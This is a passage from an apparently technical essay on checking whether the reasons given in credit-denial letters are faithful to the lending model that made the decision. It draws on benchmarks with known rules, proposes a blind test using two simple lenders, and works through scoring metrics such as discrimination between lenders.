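Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated records also come with a known formula for default, which helps to check a strange result. The applicant with the $30,809 credit limit has a credit history of more than 24 years. In the comparison with randomly chosen people who barely passed, that history counts against the applicant, adding 0.40 to the log-odds of default. Few readers would believe this. But the formula deliberately makes a very new credit file change the log-odds by

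0.6 − 3.4 × utilization

At this applicant's utilization of 53%, a very new file would lower the log-odds by 1.2. Some people in the comparison group get that reduction, but the applicant does not. The same calculation on the true formula gives 0.46, so the trained model had learned the pattern fairly well. A denial letter that gave "Your credit history is too long" as a reason would sound absurd, but the reason would be faithful to the model.

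When the researchers applied the same method of choosing reasons to the trained model and the true formula, they usually got the same main reason for a refusal. This is good evidence that training recovered the formula, but it doesn't validate the method, because a flaw in the method could affect both results in the same way.

### Tests with an answer key

To test an explanation method, researchers need a model whose rule they know. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand to follow chosen rules exactly. One network computes AND, the lenient lender's rule, and another computes OR, the strict lender's rule, each with ten inputs instead of two.

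On both rules, two methods designed for neural networks had no error. LIME's error was 0.06. A method that estimates Shapley values by sampling had an error of 0.01, and KernelSHAP, which also estimates Shapley values, had an error of about 0.35. Blattner and colleagues concluded that the choice of tool mattered more than the details of how someone used it. The gap between the two Shapley methods suggests that the details can matter just as much.

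The benchmark also exposed a bug in one software package's version of DeepLIFT, a method for explaining the outputs of neural networks. The bug assigned importance to inputs that couldn't affect the output. When Lee and colleagues corrected the calculation, the error fell from 62.9 to zero.

Even when the rule is known, there are several reasonable ways to calculate each input's share of the result if the inputs work together. Lee and colleagues calculated the correct shares by replacing inputs with reference values, so their answer key depends on that definition of a share.

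In *AGOP-IxG* (2026), Katakam, who works at the personal finance company Credit Karma, tested explanations of trained networks using synthetic data with 20 inputs, only five or six of which affected the outcome. On a task with a simple linear rule, SHAP and LIME assigned 16% and 17% of the importance to irrelevant inputs. When the relevant inputs interacted, those shares rose to 50% for SHAP and 63% for LIME, compared with 40% for Katakam's own method.

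LIME's decline on the harder task fits Blattner and colleagues' results, but the size of these errors is hard to interpret. Katakam's answer key describes how the data arose, and the networks may have learned a different rule. The outcomes contained random noise, yet the networks got every training example right, so they must have memorized some of the noise. They could have used the irrelevant inputs to do it, in which case a method that credited those inputs might be describing the network correctly. Katakam acknowledges this possibility for cases the network gets wrong, and excludes them, but it applies to the other cases too.

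Researchers can train a language model to follow a known rule. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment with two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Researchers chose random weights for five attributes of a set of options and trained the models on choices that followed those weights, without stating them. The models learned to choose by those weights. When asked how much each attribute mattered, they gave weights that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the ones they were using.

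Without this training, the same models reported weights that correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with those the trained models used. This comparison was possible because the weights were random, so common sense did not help in guessing them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a review of such experiments, cautions that training may have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model later retrieves without observing how it decides. A stored fact could be good enough for a denial letter if it still holds for the decision being explained.

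### A blind test of Lenders A and B

These benchmarks suggest a direct test of the sentence in Dana's letter. Lenders A and B suit it well because each uses a single input, so nobody has to decide how to divide the credit. The test could work as follows:

1. **Create the applicants.** Generate records in which high DTIs and many inquiries usually occur together, in the same proportions as before. As in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, hidden factors such as financial stress can produce the correlation. Leave income and monthly payments out of the file so that changing the DTI can't contradict them.
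2. **Write the rules.** Make 20 versions of Lender A and 20 of Lender B, with different cut-offs and different unrelated inputs. Give every lender a file with both a DTI field and an inquiries field, because a missing DTI field would give Lender B away.
3. **Hide the lenders' identities.** Label them with random numbers. The people or programs producing the explanations can see the applicants' records and run the models, but they can't read the rules.
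4. **Collect the explanations.** Use applicants like Dana, whom all 40 lenders refuse. For each one, ask for the main reason, and ask separately whether changing DTI alone or inquiries alone would have led to approval.
5. **Vary the two inputs independently.** Run four versions of each applicant's file through the model, and compare the results with the explanations.

Fixing the questions in advance settles what each explanation claims, a step that Shanklin and colleagues put before any check of accuracy. For Dana, the four versions give these results:

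| DTI | Inquiries | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 7 | refuses | refuses |
| 30% | 7 | approves | refuses |
| 45% | 2 | refuses | approves |
| 30% | 2 | approves | approves |

The two lenders make different decisions on the files in the two middle rows. These combinations are less common among real applicants, but each makes up a quarter of the test files. DTI and inquiries are therefore uncorrelated in the test, but they are correlated in the records used to produce the explanations. A method that learned from those records that B refuses people with high DTIs will make wrong predictions.

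Someone could get a perfect score by running the four versions themselves. That would be a perfectly good way to explain these decisions.

### Scoring the answers

Consider a method that gives DTI as the main reason every time. It is right about all 20 versions of Lender A and wrong about all 20 versions of Lender B:

share of faithful reasons = (½ × 1) + (½ × 0) = ½

The sentence is equally convincing from every lender, so the method could score 100% for plausibility and 50% for faithfulness.

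The 50% depends on the equal mix. With 36 versions of Lender A and four of Lender B, the same method would be right 90% of the time without examining any model. A better score compares its answers for the two kinds of lender:

discrimination = P(cites DTI | Lender A) − P(cites DTI | Lender B)

Always citing DTI gives 1 − 1 = 0, whatever the mix, and a perfect method gives 1 − 0 = 1.

Restricting the test to applicants like Dana matters too. Of all the applicants Lender B refuses, 20% have many inquiries and a low DTI. If the test included everyone refused, a method could cite the visible problem when there is only one, and DTI when there are two. It would be right about all of A's refusals and 20% of B's, averaging 60%, again without examining the models.

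The sample size is the number of lenders, because a fixed method applied to a fixed rule may give the same reason for every applicant like Dana. A thousand letters from one lender could therefore be no more informative than one. With 40 lenders, someone guessing by coin flip would get 27 or more right about 2% of the time.

The separate questions about DTI and inquiries catch errors that the main reason can hide. Suppose that any nonzero Shapley value counts as a claim that changing the input would change the decision, and that the software calculates the values exactly:

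| Method | Main reason correct | Answers about each input correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always citing DTI | 50% | 50% |
| Conditional Shapley values | 100% | 50% |
| Marginal Shapley values | 100% | 100% |

Conditional values rank the right input first for both lenders, but they also attribute part of the decision to the input that each lender ignores, so a denial letter that listed two reasons would include a false one.

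A second round could use the lenient and strict lenders. Marginal values attribute the denial partly to Dana's DTI and partly to her inquiries at both lenders, but fixing just one of these factors gets her approved only by the lenient lender. The method that scored 100% in the first round would therefore score 50% in the second.

The test also works for a language model that acts as the lender. Researchers could train copies of it on decisions by A or B without stating the rule, then use the four versions of each file to check what the copies learned. They should also ask a copy without this training why Dana was refused. If its answer is also her DTI, a correct answer from the copy trained on A's decisions is weak evidence, because the model gives that common-sense answer even without the training. The copy trained on B's decisions is the stronger test.

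### Following the advice and testing the cause

Editing files tests the claim about the model. To test the claim about Dana's options, researchers would have to simulate applicants like her who act on their letters and apply again. They would specify what each action changes, including side effects such as the extra credit inquiry from a consolidation loan, and count how many applicants get approved.

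The score depends on how long they wait. Paying off a card could get Dana approved by Lender A within a month, but a faithful letter from Lender B might not help anyone until their old inquiries expire.

A simulation can be wrong about what people do, so a lender would also need to follow real applicants. Applicants who pay off debt may differ in other ways from those who don't, so the lender could offer repayment help to a random group of refused applicants and compare how many in each group later get approved. It would have to keep the same model throughout, or at least record any changes.

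Simulated defaults are not evidence for the claim about the world, because the researchers decide what causes them. But simulating the two towns can show why explanations of a model aren't enough, because the towns' identical records produce identical models even though debt payments cause default in only one of them.

A method that uses only the records and the model must give the same answer about debt in both towns, and it will be wrong in one of them. If the answer must be yes or no, the method will score exactly 50%, however sophisticated it is. Better evidence has to come from changes in people's actual payments, as in the studies of mortgage relief and card repayment plans.

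### A real lender's model

Anyone with access to a real model can overwrite the DTI field and see whether the decision changes. But no such check can establish which four of 652 inputs were the principal reasons for a denial, because the answer depends on how the inputs work together and on the comparison group. Blattner and colleagues could therefore only compare the tools with one another and with random or correlated inputs.

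A lender can partly test its explanation software by adding a decoy input, correlated with DTI, to the file the software sees and removing it before the file reaches the model. Any explanation that cites the decoy is wrong, because the model never received it. This test catches some invented reasons, but it can't show whether the explanation left out a real one.

A method that succeeds with Lenders A and B might still fail with hundreds of inputs, and Lee and colleagues give a similar warning about their hand-built networks. Failure with the two lenders would be more informative, because a method that can't tell which of two inputs a simple rule uses is unlikely to do better with a complicated rule.

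The test should also score the wording of the finished letter, because a lender could identify the right four inputs and still describe one wrongly, for instance by turning "recent inquiries" into "excessive obligations". Scoring only the software's output would miss that mistake. Blattner and colleagues couldn't examine how lenders turn inputs into stock phrases, partly because the credit bureau made them hide the names of some inputs.
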